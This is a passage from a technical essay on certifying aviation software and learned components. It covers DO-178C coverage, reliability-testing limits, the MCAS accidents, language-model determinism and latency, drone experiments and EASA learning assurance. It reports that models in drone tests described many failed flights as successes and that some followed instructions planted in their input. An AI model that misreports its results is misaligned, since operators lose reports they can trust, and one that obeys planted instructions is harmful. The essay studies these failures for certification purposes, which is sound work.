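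Even small programs have too many cases to test them all. The pitch law described earlier uses a requested rate, a measured rate, an airspeed and a running sum. If each is a 16-bit number, there are 2⁶⁴ combinations, which would take about 585,000 years to test at a million per second.

DO-178C sets objectives for each assurance level. Rapita Systems, which sells software verification tools, gives the number of objectives, and Holloway's *Towards Understanding the DO-178C / ED-12C Assurance Case* describes how much of the code the tests must exercise.

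| Level | Worst failure condition | Objectives | Required coverage of the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | Modified condition/decision coverage |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | Every decision has gone each way |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement has run |
| D | Minor | 26 | None |
| E | No safety effect | 0 | None |

The largest step after level E is between D and C, where developers must start providing evidence about the detailed design and the source code. Levels A and B differ by only two objectives, but level A requires more of the checking to be independent. Ansys' *What is DO-178C* explains that independent verification must be done by someone who did not produce the item.

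At level A, Zietsman notes, the links between requirements and code run through four layers. For the rate limiter in the pitch example, they might look like this:

- **System requirement:** one false sensor reading must not cause an abrupt change in pitch.
- **High-level software requirement:** the elevator command may change by no more than 0.6 degrees per cycle.
- **Low-level software requirement:** if the new command differs from the previous one by more than 0.6 degrees, output the previous command plus or minus 0.6.
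- **Source code:** the few lines that do this.

Reviewers check each layer against the one above it. Engineers then write tests whose expected results come from the requirements, not the code. One test could reuse the sudden 8-degree command from the earlier example, and others would try a large change in the opposite direction and a change of exactly 0.6. If a reviewer finds a line of code that switches the limiter off at high speed, and no requirement mentions it, the developers must justify or remove it. They cannot justify the individual weights of a learned component in this way.

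Under DO-178C, developers choose their own development process. With the certification authority's approval, they can also replace the activities the standard describes with others that meet the same objectives.

### A coverage example with three inputs

After the tests have run, engineers use structural coverage analysis to measure which parts of the code the tests exercised. The analysis shows where the requirements-based tests were insufficient, and it can expose code that doesn't trace to any requirement. Holloway stresses that this analysis is not a kind of testing.

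Consider software that trims an aircraft nose-down only if the flaps are up, the autopilot is off and the angle of attack is high. The code makes one decision from three conditions:

trim = flaps_up AND autopilot_off AND angle_high

Modified condition/decision coverage requires tests showing that each condition can change the outcome by itself. Four tests are enough here.

| Test | Flaps up | Autopilot off | Angle high | Trim nose-down |
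|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | True | True | True | Yes |
| 2 | False | True | True | No |
| 3 | True | False | True | No |
| 4 | True | True | False | No |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in the flaps and have different outcomes, so the flaps independently affect the outcome. Tests 1 and 3 show the same for the autopilot, and tests 1 and 4 for the angle.

Suppose the programmer typed OR in place of the second AND, making the code flaps_up AND (autopilot_off OR angle_high). Test 1 runs the trim command, which satisfies level C, and gives the right answer. Tests 1 and 2 make the decision both true and false, which satisfies level B, and both give the right answer. The mistake appears only in tests 3 and 4, where the faulty code trims the nose down, contrary to the requirement.

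Trying every combination of three conditions would take eight tests instead of four. With ten conditions it would take 1,024, while modified condition/decision coverage can need as few as 11. According to Holloway, the committee behind DO-178B chose this measure as a compromise because it wanted level A developers to explore the logic fully but accepted that full truth tables were impractical. Three aircraft programmes had already used a similar method borrowed from hardware testing.

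### Why testing cannot prove one in a billion

A manufacturer might hope to skip all this and simply run the finished system until its reliability is beyond doubt. The arithmetic rules that out for the top grade. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for n hours without failing is e^(−λn). The 95% upper bound on λ is the rate at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

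e^(−λn) = 0.05, so λ = −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3 / n

Turning this round gives the length of the test.

| Failure rate to show, per hour | Failure-free hours needed | Time on one test rig running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4 months |
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

A hundred rigs could complete the hours in the second row in about four months, so statistical testing can provide useful evidence about a major failure condition. The last row would take a thousand rigs 340 years. The tests must also resemble real flying, and any relevant change to the software restarts the count of test hours. Service experience also falls short. The A330 design had flown 28 million hours by the time investigators reported on the Qantas accident. Even with no accident, those hours would have supported a bound of only about 10⁻⁷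 per hour on the failure rate.

Two papers from 1993 set out this limit. In one of them, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued that redundancy does not get around it. Two programs that each fail once in 100,000 hours will rarely fail together if their failures are independent. But engineers would have to prove that independence, and testing for it takes as long as testing for the original target. In a 1986 experiment, Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of one program through a million tests, and the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

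Littlewood and Strigini, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, made the point in terms of belief. Someone who starts with no opinion about the failure rate and then sees n hours without a failure should put the chance of surviving another m hours at n / (n + m). After a thousand hours without a failure, the chance of surviving another thousand is therefore one half, and those hours provide very little evidence about the next billion. Both papers claim that nobody can demonstrate this level of reliability by testing before the software enters service, not that such reliable software cannot exist.

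Certification has never required such a demonstration. Authorities accept development assurance for software and apply failure probabilities only to hardware. This practice does not explain why meeting 71 objectives should make a catastrophic error rare enough.

Strigini and Povyakalo offered a better answer in *Software Fault-Freeness and Reliability Predictions* (2013). Careful development can make it likely that a program has no faults of the relevant kind at all, and a program without faults will not fail however long it runs. If p is the probability that the program is fault-free, then

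P(no failure in service) = p + (1 − p) × P(no failure in service, given some fault) ≥ p

With p at 0.9, the chance of a lifetime without failure is at least 90%, whether that lifetime is a thousand hours or a billion. Early service then adds evidence about the remaining 10% while the fleet is still small. The weak point is p, which no test of the program itself can establish. It has to come from judgement and the record of other software built in the same way.

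A more recent proposal also uses statistics but aims to require fewer tests. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) want an authority to set an acceptable failure probability. A tool then checks whether a neural network meets it by sampling small random changes to the network's inputs, fitting a normal distribution to the network's scores, and estimating the probability of an error from the distribution's tail. On collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, the tool's estimates came within 1% of exact counts and took under 16 minutes instead of hours.

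An error of 1% is still ten million times larger than 10⁻⁹. To cover a whole class of inputs, the method relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sample average is likely to be from the true average. Under this inequality, estimating an average to within 1% with 95% confidence takes about 18,000 samples, and estimating it to within 10⁻⁹ takes about 2 × 10¹⁸. Levy and Perl also acknowledge that the assumption of a normal distribution does not always hold. Their method could help to compare networks or support a modest target, but the limit described in 1993 still applies.

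That leaves the record of conventional software, which looks excellent, as the main evidence for the present system. Holloway wrote that nobody had attributed a fatal commercial accident to a software error. Levy and Perl made a similar claim in 2026 about software certified under DO-178. Both claims depend on what counts as a software error.

### MCAS and the limits of correct software

Two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killed 346 people. In both, a flight control function called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) pushed the nose down in response to a false angle-of-attack reading. The software contained no learned component and did what its requirements specified.

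Boeing added MCAS because the 737 MAX's larger engines, mounted further forward, changed how it handled at high angles of attack. With the flaps up and the autopilot off, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. According to the US House transportation committee's 2020 report, *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, the first version worked only in certain high-speed manoeuvres, when both the angle of attack and the acceleration were high, and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees.

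In 2016, after flight tests, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. The stabiliser has less effect at those speeds, so Boeing raised the limit on how far MCAS could move it to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original. Boeing also removed the acceleration condition, which left the angle of attack as the main trigger. The US Department of Transportation's inspector general reported in 2020 that Boeing had not sent the FAA certification documents detailing the change. FAA flight-test staff knew of the change, but key certification engineers told the inspector general that they did not.

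In a 2019 report on the assumptions behind the safety assessment, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that Boeing had graded an unintended activation in normal flight as major because it expected pilots to recognise the stabiliser's movement and counter it with the control column and trim switches. Boeing's simulator tests reproduced that movement but not the sensor failure that could cause it. In the accidents, the false sensor reading also set off a stall warning that shook the control column, along with airspeed and altitude alerts, and the crews had to find the cause among all of these.

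The grade also allowed MCAS to rely on only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors on any given flight. Suppose such a sensor gives a false high reading once in 100,000 hours, a figure invented for illustration. That rate meets the limit for a major condition but exceeds the limit for a catastrophic one by a factor of 10,000. If the failure had been graded catastrophic, the ban on catastrophic single failures would have ruled out the design at any rate of sensor error.

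The left sensor on the Indonesian flight read about 21 degrees too high, according to the final report of that country's accident investigators (2019). MCAS trimmed the nose down, the captain trimmed it back up, and a few seconds later MCAS started again because the reading was still high. This happened more than 20 times before the crew lost control. The evening before, another crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault and landed safely after switching off the electric trim. The safety assessment depended on Boeing's assumption about pilots holding for every crew, but it held only for the earlier crew.

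The coverage example above is a simplified version of the MCAS trigger. Its four tests would all pass on an aircraft with a broken sensor, because the code receives "angle high" as true and responds as required. Traceability would not have helped either, since every line could trace back to a requirement. As Holloway explains, DO-178C assumes the system's requirements are safe, so correct software is safe only if those requirements include everything needed for safety. In *Explicate '78*, a reconstruction of the argument behind DO-178C, Holloway and Graydon (2018) list DO-178C's reliance on a separate safety process as their first observation. The MCAS error was in that process. The claim that no DO-178 software has caused a crash holds only if it excludes software that correctly carries out a dangerous requirement.

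Boeing fixed MCAS by changing its requirements. The revised system compares both sensors, activates only once for each high-angle event and cannot command more than the pilot can counter with the control column. According to the FAA's notice, a law Congress passed in 2020 requires manufacturers to disclose the design and failure modes of any system that changes an airliner's flight path without a command from the crew. They must also report later changes that would materially alter those disclosures.

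A manufacturer could easily make the same mistake with a language model that advises a crew. It might assume that the pilots will notice a wrong suggestion, grade the error as minor, and then build the surrounding software perfectly to that grade. Before accepting the grade, the assessor should ask for simulator trials in which crews receive the wrong suggestion along with every other alert the same fault would produce.

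## Testing a generative model against flight control requirements

Once the assessor knows how much proof a function needs, they test the proposed model against that function's requirements. The applicant has to supply the evidence. The FAA explains that its regulations require the aircraft's designer to show that a system performs its intended function and that the design keeps the effects of failures acceptable. A generative model, like any other component, is therefore not presumed to comply. Two common objections, that a model's output varies and that it is too slow, have technical answers, but the objections about evidence are harder to answer.

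### Repeatable output

Setting a language model's temperature to zero turns off random sampling, so the software always takes the token with the highest score. The output can still vary, although many users assume it is repeatable. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, reports a test in which researchers asked a large model about Richard Feynman 1,000 times at temperature zero and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City".

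The variation comes from rounding. A computer stores a number with a limited number of digits and rounds after every addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that adds 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in a 16-bit format common for language models. Just above 1, that format can only store values about 0.0078 apart. If the computer adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.0043, which is more than half that gap, so the total rounds up to 1.0078. If it adds 0.0016 to 1 first, the result rounds back to 1, and adding 0.0027 also gives 1.

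The order changes because of batching. A server handles several users' requests together, and *LLM-42* (2026) explains that the graphics processor divides up its sums differently depending on the number of requests. One user's answer can therefore depend on how busy the server is. Thinking Machines Lab found that a server given exactly the same set of requests returns the same results. It also found that the unpredictable order in which the processor's many cores finish, a popular explanation for the variation, plays no part in normal text generation.

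Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how batching affects the output of a small model trained on school mathematics problems. They ran 256 test questions alone and then in batches of 32, and 53.8% of the answers changed in at least one token. No token changed in control runs that repeated the same input alone. Batching alters a token only where the two highest scores are nearly tied, but a single altered token can change the rest of the answer. Yuan and colleagues ran one reasoning model on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. Its score on a competition mathematics test had a standard deviation of about nine percentage points.

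Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that batching had no effect on the gap between the two top scores with 512-token inputs, but changed it in about 54% of steps with 384-token inputs and a batch of 16. A manufacturer that tested only 512-token inputs would wrongly conclude that its system was repeatable.

Engineers can control all of these causes. An onboard computer can process one request at a time on fixed hardware and software, so the batch size never changes. Even a busy server can give repeatable output. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the model's operations to add numbers in the same order at every batch size, and all 1,000 answers became identical. In a separate speed test, the change increased the running time from 26 to 42 seconds. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes the same approach in a second program for running language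 models. Using 32-bit numbers also helps, but Yuan and colleagues still measured small differences on some tests, so higher precision does not replace a fixed order.

Comparing the outputs of redundant computers remains a problem. The A330's paired channels compare two numbers and accept a small difference. If two differently built processors ran the same language model, rounding differences could make one output "climb" and the other "descend", and no numerical tolerance can reconcile those words. The designers would have to make both processors compute identical bits, or have the model output a number that the channels can compare.

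### A token in one control cycle

Flight control software also has to finish on time. Take a hypothetical model with seven billion weights of one byte each, on a computer that can read 100 gigabytes per second from memory. The weights do not fit in the processor's own small, fast memory, so it has to read all of them again for every token. The shortest possible time per token is

7 × 10⁹ bytes ÷ (100 × 10⁹ bytes per second) = 0.07 seconds, or 70 milliseconds

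If the control cycle is 12.5 milliseconds, more than five cycles pass before the first token appears. A command of ten tokens takes at least 0.7 seconds, or 56 cycles. A faster processor would not help, because memory bandwidth limits the speed. Producing one token per cycle would require a memory bandwidth of 560 gigabytes per second.

A smaller model can fit into the cycle. With 100 million weights, the same computer needs about 1 millisecond per token, so a ten-token command takes 10 milliseconds and leaves only 2.5 milliseconds for everything else. Faster memory, or weights stored in fewer bits, would reduce the time further.

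These figures are lower limits, and real systems are slower. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs as Generalist Vision-Language-Action Agents for Drone Control* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model with two billion weights, running on a data-centre graphics processor, took 0.44 seconds for 30 tokens, or about 15 milliseconds each.

A control loop also needs a guaranteed maximum response time, which an average does not provide. *Agentic Harness for Drone Command and Control* (Ramos Silva and Burke, 2026) reports drone flights in which the median response time ranged from 0.6 to 3.1 seconds depending on the model, and response time had no upper limit. A designer could set a limit by running the model on board and fixing the length of its input and output. The processor would then perform the same operations every time, which would make the worst case easier to analyse.

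Shrinking the model also makes it less capable. Ramos Silva and Burke tested three models with up to eight billion weights on a laptop. Two of them each passed two of eight simulated missions, and the third passed one. Even a model with 100 million weights would perform about 200 million arithmetic operations per token, while the pitch law described earlier needs about ten per cycle.

### The broken link from requirements to weights

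The FAA argues that requirements cannot be traced all the way to code when a component learns its behaviour. To meet a requirement to estimate the angle of attack to within 0.5 degrees, for example, developers collect data, and a training program adjusts the weights until the error is small. Nobody writes an intermediate requirement to justify setting a particular weight to 0.31. In the FAA's description, the trained network replaces the lower-level requirements, so the designer cannot derive those requirements or show that they cover the higher-level ones. Programmers can still trace the code that runs the network, but only as far as the network's definition.

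Code coverage does not fill the gap. The central part of a program that runs a neural network looks like this:

total = 0
for each input: total = total + weight × input
output = total

With the inputs 1.0 and 0.52 and the weights 0.8 and 1.5, the output is 1.58, the same sum as in the pitch example. If training had set the first weight to −0.8, the output would be −0.02. One test runs every line in either case, so coverage is 100% even with the bad weights. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for Leonardo Helicopters, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, make the same point about whole networks in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. They note that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree. Coverage analysis helped to expose the mistyped OR in the earlier trim example because the logic was in the code, but a neural network's logic is in its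 weights, which the code treats as data.

The FAA concludes that its existing software guidance is not adequate for learned components. It also concludes that failure analysis becomes harder because a network's abnormal behaviour may not be identifiable in advance.

A learned component can still be assessed. Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that the outputs of such components are "neither random nor unpredictable". The FAA proposes dividing the work into two steps. First, the applicant treats the trained model as a mathematical function and shows that it is acceptable. Then programmers implement the function on the aircraft's computer, a step the FAA describes as entirely traditional.

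Moving the trained model to the on-board computer still needs care, because that computer may round numbers differently from the one used for training. *Implementation of airborne ML models with semantics preservation* (Valot, Fabre and colleagues, 2025) sets out a method for checking that the move preserves the model's meaning. Developers first write a description of the model, independent of the training software, that lists every operation and how they connect. The on-board version preserves the model's meaning if it follows that description and still meets every accuracy limit that the trained model met.

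Suppose the error limit for the angle-of-attack estimate is 0.5 degrees and the trained model's largest error on the test data is 0.42 degrees, which leaves a margin of 0.08 degrees. If the on-board version never differs from the trained model by more than 0.08 degrees on the same data, its error there cannot exceed 0.5 degrees, and the developers do not have to repeat the original accuracy tests.

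Valot and colleagues define four levels of detail for the description:

- **Level 0** gives only the mathematical formulas.
- **Level 1** adds the number formats, such as 32-bit or 8-bit.
- **Level 2** fixes the order of every elementary operation.
- **Level 3** assigns operations to parts of the processor and fixes the rounding, so that the results match bit for bit.

Each level requires more resources and leaves a smaller discrepancy. In several industrial examples, the researchers found that the on-board versions could keep the required properties even with less precise numbers.

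A margin of 0.08 degrees makes sense for a component that outputs an angle. For a language model, a much smaller discrepancy can change a token, and every later token depends on that one. Its developers would probably need level 3, which is expensive but possible. They would then have an exact copy of the trained model on the aircraft, but would still have to show that the trained model was acceptable.

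### Open-ended inputs and no precise function

To show that a function is acceptable, an applicant has to define the inputs it may receive and how it should respond to them. The pitch law receives four numbers, which have too many combinations to test them all, but the numbers are ordered. If the gyroscope reads 2.05 degrees per second, the correct command lies between those for 2.0 and 2.1, and an engineer can prove that the law behaves this way over the whole range.

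Text has no such order, so messages that look alike can have opposite meanings, as "Descend to 5,000 feet" and "Do not descend to 5,000 feet" do. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ messages of 20 tokens, compared with about 10¹⁹ combinations of inputs for the pitch law. Good answers to a million test messages give little assurance about the next one. Someone may also plant instructions in the text to misuse the model, and Ramos Silva and Burke found that some models followed such instructions.

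A developer can limit the input to a few fixed fields and require the output in a fixed format. This helps, but correctly formatted output can still be wrong. *PilotBench* (2026) tested 41 language models on records of general aviation flights, which are mostly private and light aircraft. Each model received a series of past positions and had to predict the next position and the aircraft's attitude, but none of them controlled a flight. One small model kept to the required format, but only 0.7% of its output was valid, compared with 88.8% for a much larger model. The errors were smallest in cruise and largest in climb.

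A language model's intended function is just as hard to define. Developers train the model to continue text and then to follow instructions, and neither is a flight function. A requirement such as "give the crew a helpful answer" has no definite pass or fail criterion. A developer could choose a narrower task, such as converting an air traffic controller's altitude instruction into a number. Each valid instruction would then have one right answer, and testers could count the errors.

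The FAA is exploring a framework that would require three properties: intent, correctness and innocuity. Innocuity means that whatever a system contains beyond its intended function does no unacceptable harm, and the FAA calls this the largest challenge for AI. Developers can delete stray code from a conventional program, but a language model used to convert altitudes keeps everything else it has learned. It can also write a plausible clearance that no controller gave, and nobody knows how to find that ability in the weights and be certain of removing it.

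### Unknown training data and new versions

The behaviour of a learned component depends on whether its training data covered the conditions it will meet. A company that buys a general language model usually does not know what was in that data, so it cannot tell which conditions are missing or whether its test questions were included. If they were, a high score may only reflect memorised answers.

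According to Ramos Silva and Burke, EASA's proposed Issue 03 treats a large general-purpose model as an off-the-shelf component, because the user has no control over how its supplier designed it. The draft accepts such a model only up to assurance level D, and only if the model cannot contribute to anything worse than a slight degradation. If EASA adopts this wording, an off-the-shelf language model could not command an airliner's elevator, however well it performed in tests.

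Suppliers also replace their models. *Watchdogs and Oracles* (Ferrando, 2025) describes language models as "continually updated" and calls it impractical to verify them formally before use. The description "continually updated" fits a model that a company reaches over the internet, which the supplier can change between two flights, but a manufacturer can keep a downloaded copy with fixed weights unchanged for years.

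Park and colleagues' results show why each new version of a model needs new evidence. They trained the two-billion-weight model further on drone data, which raised its success rate as the pilot of a simulated drone from 0 to 31%. Its scores on general benchmarks held up, but its success rate at directing four other drones fell from 33% to 3%. A manufacturer that relied on the general benchmarks would have missed that loss.

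### Experiments with language models flying drones

In Park and colleagues' single-drone tests, the model received a camera image and an instruction such as "go to the white car". At each step it chose one of four actions: fly towards a point in the image, turn, stop to think, or signal that it had arrived. A conventional controller turned the choice into a movement of at most 3 metres, and ordinary flight software kept the drone stable. The ten models took 0.6 to 3.5 seconds per step.

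The best model, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, succeeded in 64% of its 160 simulated runs. The faster of the leading models did better on moving targets, although the targets moved at no more than 0.3 metres per second. Small models often failed in a different way, by not declaring that they had arrived. One came close enough to the target in 63% of its runs but succeeded in only 21%, mostly for this reason.

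Park and colleagues also flew small real drones. Their small, specially trained model succeeded in 11 of 20 flights (55%) and Gemini 3.7 Flash in 9 of 20 (45%), a difference of only two flights. The result for moving targets is more informative, because the small model succeeded in 5 of 10 flights and Gemini in none. They attribute this gap to Gemini's slower responses and the extra delay of the radio links.

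Ramos Silva and Burke gave models 98 functions, such as taking off or flying to a given point, and scored 1,010 simulated flights. Two widely used autopilots, ArduPilot and PX4, controlled the aircraft's attitude and position hundreds of times a second. Eleven models attempted the main set of missions. On the six routine ones, eight passed at least 90% of their flights with ArduPilot, and seven did so with PX4. The real pass rates may be somewhat lower, because the researchers repeated some failed flights after fixing faults in their own software but did not repeat successful ones in the same way.

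These scores also leave out a timing requirement. One mission required a hover of about ten seconds before landing. Only 26 of 110 flights came within two seconds of that, and 53 hovered for less than eight seconds. When the researchers included hover time in the scores, the number of models above 90% fell from eight to one with ArduPilot and from seven to three with PX4. A language model has no clock and can wait only by calling another function.

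The models also misreported results, describing 62 of 124 failed flights as successes. In 28 of those 62, the error came at least partly from a message in the researchers' software, such as "success" when the autopilot had accepted a command but the aircraft had not yet moved. A flight function that depends on whether an action is complete therefore has to get that information from the aircraft's sensors.

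The team also scored 27 flights with real quadcopters, and 25 passed. The quadcopters flew in a netted cage under a 3-metre ceiling, with a safety pilot ready to cut the motors by radio.

An earlier experiment, *Taking Flight with Dialogue* (2025), used language models to navigate a drone with a PX4 autopilot. The best combination of models completed 40% of its missions. The failures included issuing invalid commands, repeating commands needlessly, and missing or wrongly reporting objects. The later results are much better, but the missions were different, so the gap is only a rough sign of progress.

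In all three experiments, the language model chose goals and conventional software closed the inner control loop. If a model had paused for three seconds, the autopilot would have kept the drone level. The success rates therefore provide some evidence of how well language models choose the next action, but not that one could replace a pitch law. Ramos Silva and Burke conclude that their design suits commands on a timescale of seconds, but not any function that needs a guaranteed response time.

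Even as tests of choosing goals, the experiments are small by aviation standards. Each model flew the six routine missions about five times on each autopilot. Passing all 30 flights would support only the claim that a model fails in fewer than about one flight in ten.

### Engineering limits and missing evidence

A language model with 100 million frozen weights, a fixed order of additions and a limit of ten tokens per command would produce repeatable output and could plausibly meet a 12.5-millisecond cycle. Larger models will fit into the same cycle as memory gets faster. An assessor should therefore ask how the proposed model runs rather than reject it merely because language models are "random" or slow.

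Faster hardware does not supply the missing evidence. The manufacturer can provide some of it by training the model on its own documented data, restricting the inputs and defining one narrow task. Each step makes the model less like a general language model and more like the small, specialised networks for which regulators are developing learning assurance. For a general model, nobody can yet show that its abilities outside that task are harmless, and testing cannot make up for that at the failure rates a critical function requires.

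For the pitch law, a manufacturer would also have to justify replacing a short formula that already works. The case for a learned component is stronger for tasks where nobody can write down a good rule, such as recognising a runway in a camera image, and a network for that task does not have to be a language model.

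## What must be confirmed before a learned component is approved

A small network that finds the runway in a camera image could realistically be approved if its manufacturer can show that what it learned is acceptable. European and American regulators have published much of what they would ask for, but as of December 2026 most of the detailed methods are still drafts. An assessor therefore needs to know what to confirm and how much weight each document carries.

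### Learning assurance, step by step

EASA uses the term "learning assurance" for evidence about data, training and generalisation (how well a model performs on inputs that were not in its training data). This evidence replaces the documented link from requirements to code, which is lost when a component learns its behaviour.

Engineers usually draw conventional development as a V. They work down one side from requirements to code and up the other, testing each layer against the requirements opposite it. In Issue 02 of its concept paper, EASA joins two Vs into a W. The left V produces and checks a trained model, and the right V produces and checks the version that will run on the aircraft. For a network that finds the runway, the steps look like this:

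1. Developers take the requirements that the system design assigns to the network, such as an accuracy limit, and write down the operational design domain, the range of conditions in which the network has to work.
2. They collect images across that domain, label each one with the true position of the runway, and divide them into training, validation and test sets.
3. They choose the type of network, the training method and the measures by which they will judge the result.
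4. They train candidate networks on the training set and use the validation set to choose between them.
5. They run the chosen network on the test set, which has played no part so far. This brings them to the middle peak of the W.
6. They convert the network for the on-board computer, for example by storing its weights with fewer digits.
7. They check the converted network on that computer, and then as part of the whole system.
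8. People who did not do the work check the data and the training against their own requirements.
9. The developers show that the finished component meets the requirements from step 1.

The test set has to stay untouched until developers have chosen a network, because a score used to make the choice will usually overstate the chosen network's accuracy. Suppose developers train 50 networks, each of which is wrong on 1% of images, and compare them on the same 1,000 images. The networks make ten errors on average, but by chance the best of the 50 will usually make only about four. If the developers reported that score, the network's error rate would appear to be less than half of what it is. On 1,000 new images, it would make about ten errors.

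According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA accepts in its proposed Issue 03 that nobody can verify every possible behaviour of a learned system, and it treats the operational design domain as a "proxy" for traceability. An engineer can't trace a particular output to the requirement that produced it, but can show that the input lay within the conditions that the data covered.

EASA has also managed a two-year research project funded by the EU's Horizon Europe programme. In it, Airbus Protect, the French measurement laboratory LNE and the company Numalis looked for what EASA calls concrete means of compliance. They studied how to show that data are complete and representative, and that a model generalises and is robust.

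### Eleven confirmations in order

In its September 2026 paper for Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA suggests questions for a regulator to ask about a proposed AI system. The table combines those questions with the steps of learning assurance, in the order the work is done.

| | Confirm | Evidence that would count | Sign that it is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Intended function | A written task with inputs, outputs, an accuracy limit and a list of excluded uses | A requirement that any answer would satisfy |
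| 2 | Operational design domain | A range for every condition that affects the input, and a way to detect when the aircraft leaves it | A phrase such as "normal operations" |
| 3 | Worst failure condition | A safety assessment that covers plausible wrong outputs as well as missing ones, in the worst phase of flight | A low grade that rests on the crew noticing the error, with no trials |
| 4 | Data quality | Records of where the data came from, who labelled them, how many labels are wrong and how many samples cover each condition | Unknown sources, or conditions with few samples |
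| 5 | Generalisation | Results on untouched test data, separately for each condition, with a statistical bound | A single average score |
| 6 | Robustness | Results with noise, glare, dirt, tilt and sensor faults | Tests on clean inputs only |
| 7 | Faithful implementation | The same test data run on the on-board computer, with the differences and the longest running time | Results from a development machine only |
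| 8 | Human role | Simulator trials in normal and abnormal conditions, with a working alert and override | "The pilot monitors the system" |
| 9 | Security | An analysis of who could alter the data, weights or inputs, with tests of likely attacks | An assessment that considers only accidental faults |
| 10 | Monitoring in service | Recorded outputs, an independent source to compare them with, and a limit that triggers action | No way to tell that performance has fallen |
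| 11 | Re-approval after change | An identified version, and a rule for which tests to repeat after a change in weights, hardware or operating conditions | A supplier that can update the model without notice |

The order of these steps matters because a manufacturer that tests first and describes the operational design domain afterwards can draw the limits around the conditions where the network did well. The failure condition comes before the data because it determines how much evidence the later steps need, a principle EASA calls proportionality. According to the essay, the proposed Issue 03 would always require applicants to carry out the first analysis of function, safety, security and ethics in full, and only the depth of the later work would vary.

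### A network that keeps an aircraft on the runway

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) examines a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft to the centre line after touchdown. The FAA funded the study, but the findings are not FAA policy. Three cameras, one on the nose and one on each wing, would each feed a separate network. Each network would estimate the aircraft's distance from the centre line and the angle between its heading and the runway. The flight management system would combine the networks' estimates and send commands to the autopilot.

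The researchers used a network and images that others had published. The images come from a flight simulator and show one runway from a camera on the right wing of a small Cessna. Software crops out the sky and the aircraft's nose, converts the picture to greyscale, divides it into 128 squares and keeps the average brightness of each square's 16 brightest pixels. The network processes these 128 values and has only about 2,300 weights and other constants.

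Its makers trained one version on each of four lighting conditions and a fifth on all four, a total of 179,327 images. They tested the networks on another 26,396 images. Each score below is the squared error in distance plus the squared error in angle, so lower is better.

| Training images | Morning | Afternoon | Overcast | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morning only | 2.3 | 4.7 | 2.9 | 103.4 |
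| Afternoon only | 3.9 | 3.3 | 3.3 | 68.9 |
| Overcast only | 2.6 | 3.9 | 1.2 | 78.5 |
| Night only | 69.6 | 71.1 | 58.1 | 21.6 |
| All four | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 15.7 |

A single average over all conditions would hide poor performance at night. The networks trained without night images failed badly at night. Training on all conditions helped a great deal, but the combined network's night score is still four to six times as bad as its daytime scores. More night images may not fix this, because the training set already had slightly more of them than of any other kind, and the network trained only on night images did worse than the combined one. The software may discard information the network needs in the dark when it prepares the images, but the scores aren't enough to confirm that.

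An assessor could not accept or reject the network on these scores, because they combine errors in distance and angle. The typical error behind the night score would be the square root of 15.7, which is about 4 metres if the whole score came from distance or about 4 degrees if it all came from angle. The safety assessment needs a separate error limit for each quantity and a count of how often the network exceeds it.

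Even if none of the 6,652 night images in the test set exceeded the limit, the 3/n rule used earlier for reliability testing would show only that the failure rate is below about one image in 2,200, with 95% confidence. That assumes the images are independent, but the simulated camera took one per second, and neighbouring images show nearly the same view. The result would also apply to only one simulated runway.

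There are also gaps earlier in the list. One example requirement is that the system "shall compute the angle" between the aircraft and the runway during approach and landing. It sets no accuracy limit, so a network that was wrong by 20 degrees would satisfy it. The images show an aircraft moving along the runway, so they don't cover the approach. They also come only from the right wing, although the proposed system would use the same kind of network for cameras on the nose and left wing.

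Paul and colleagues grade both lost steering and incorrect steering as catastrophic, whether or not a pilot can override the autopilot. To reduce wrong answers, they put a filter in front of each network to reject images unlike the training data. But a rejected image produces no output, so a stricter filter makes incorrect steering less likely and lost steering more likely. In fog, all three filters might reject their images at once.

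The flight management system has to announce a failure when all three estimates disagree for ten cycles in a row. This would catch three networks that fail in different ways, but not three similar networks that make the same mistake on a dark runway, because their estimates would agree.

Another example requirement, for robustness, is that the training data include all known "non-adversarial" variations of the input. The security analysis must therefore cover deliberate interference, such as a bright light aimed at the cameras. After approval, the operator could check the network by comparing its estimates with a precise satellite position recorded during each landing. A new camera or lens would change every input, so the manufacturer would have to collect new images and repeat the tests from confirmation 4 onward.

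Faulting the researchers for these gaps would be unfair because they built the example to test a method of argument and assumed level A to make the test hard.

### Overarching Properties

That method uses the Overarching Properties, the three-part framework mentioned earlier, which the FAA is exploring with NASA. A product is acceptable if it has all three:

- **Intent:** the requirements correctly and completely describe what people want the product to do.
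- **Correctness:** the product meets those requirements under foreseeable operating conditions.
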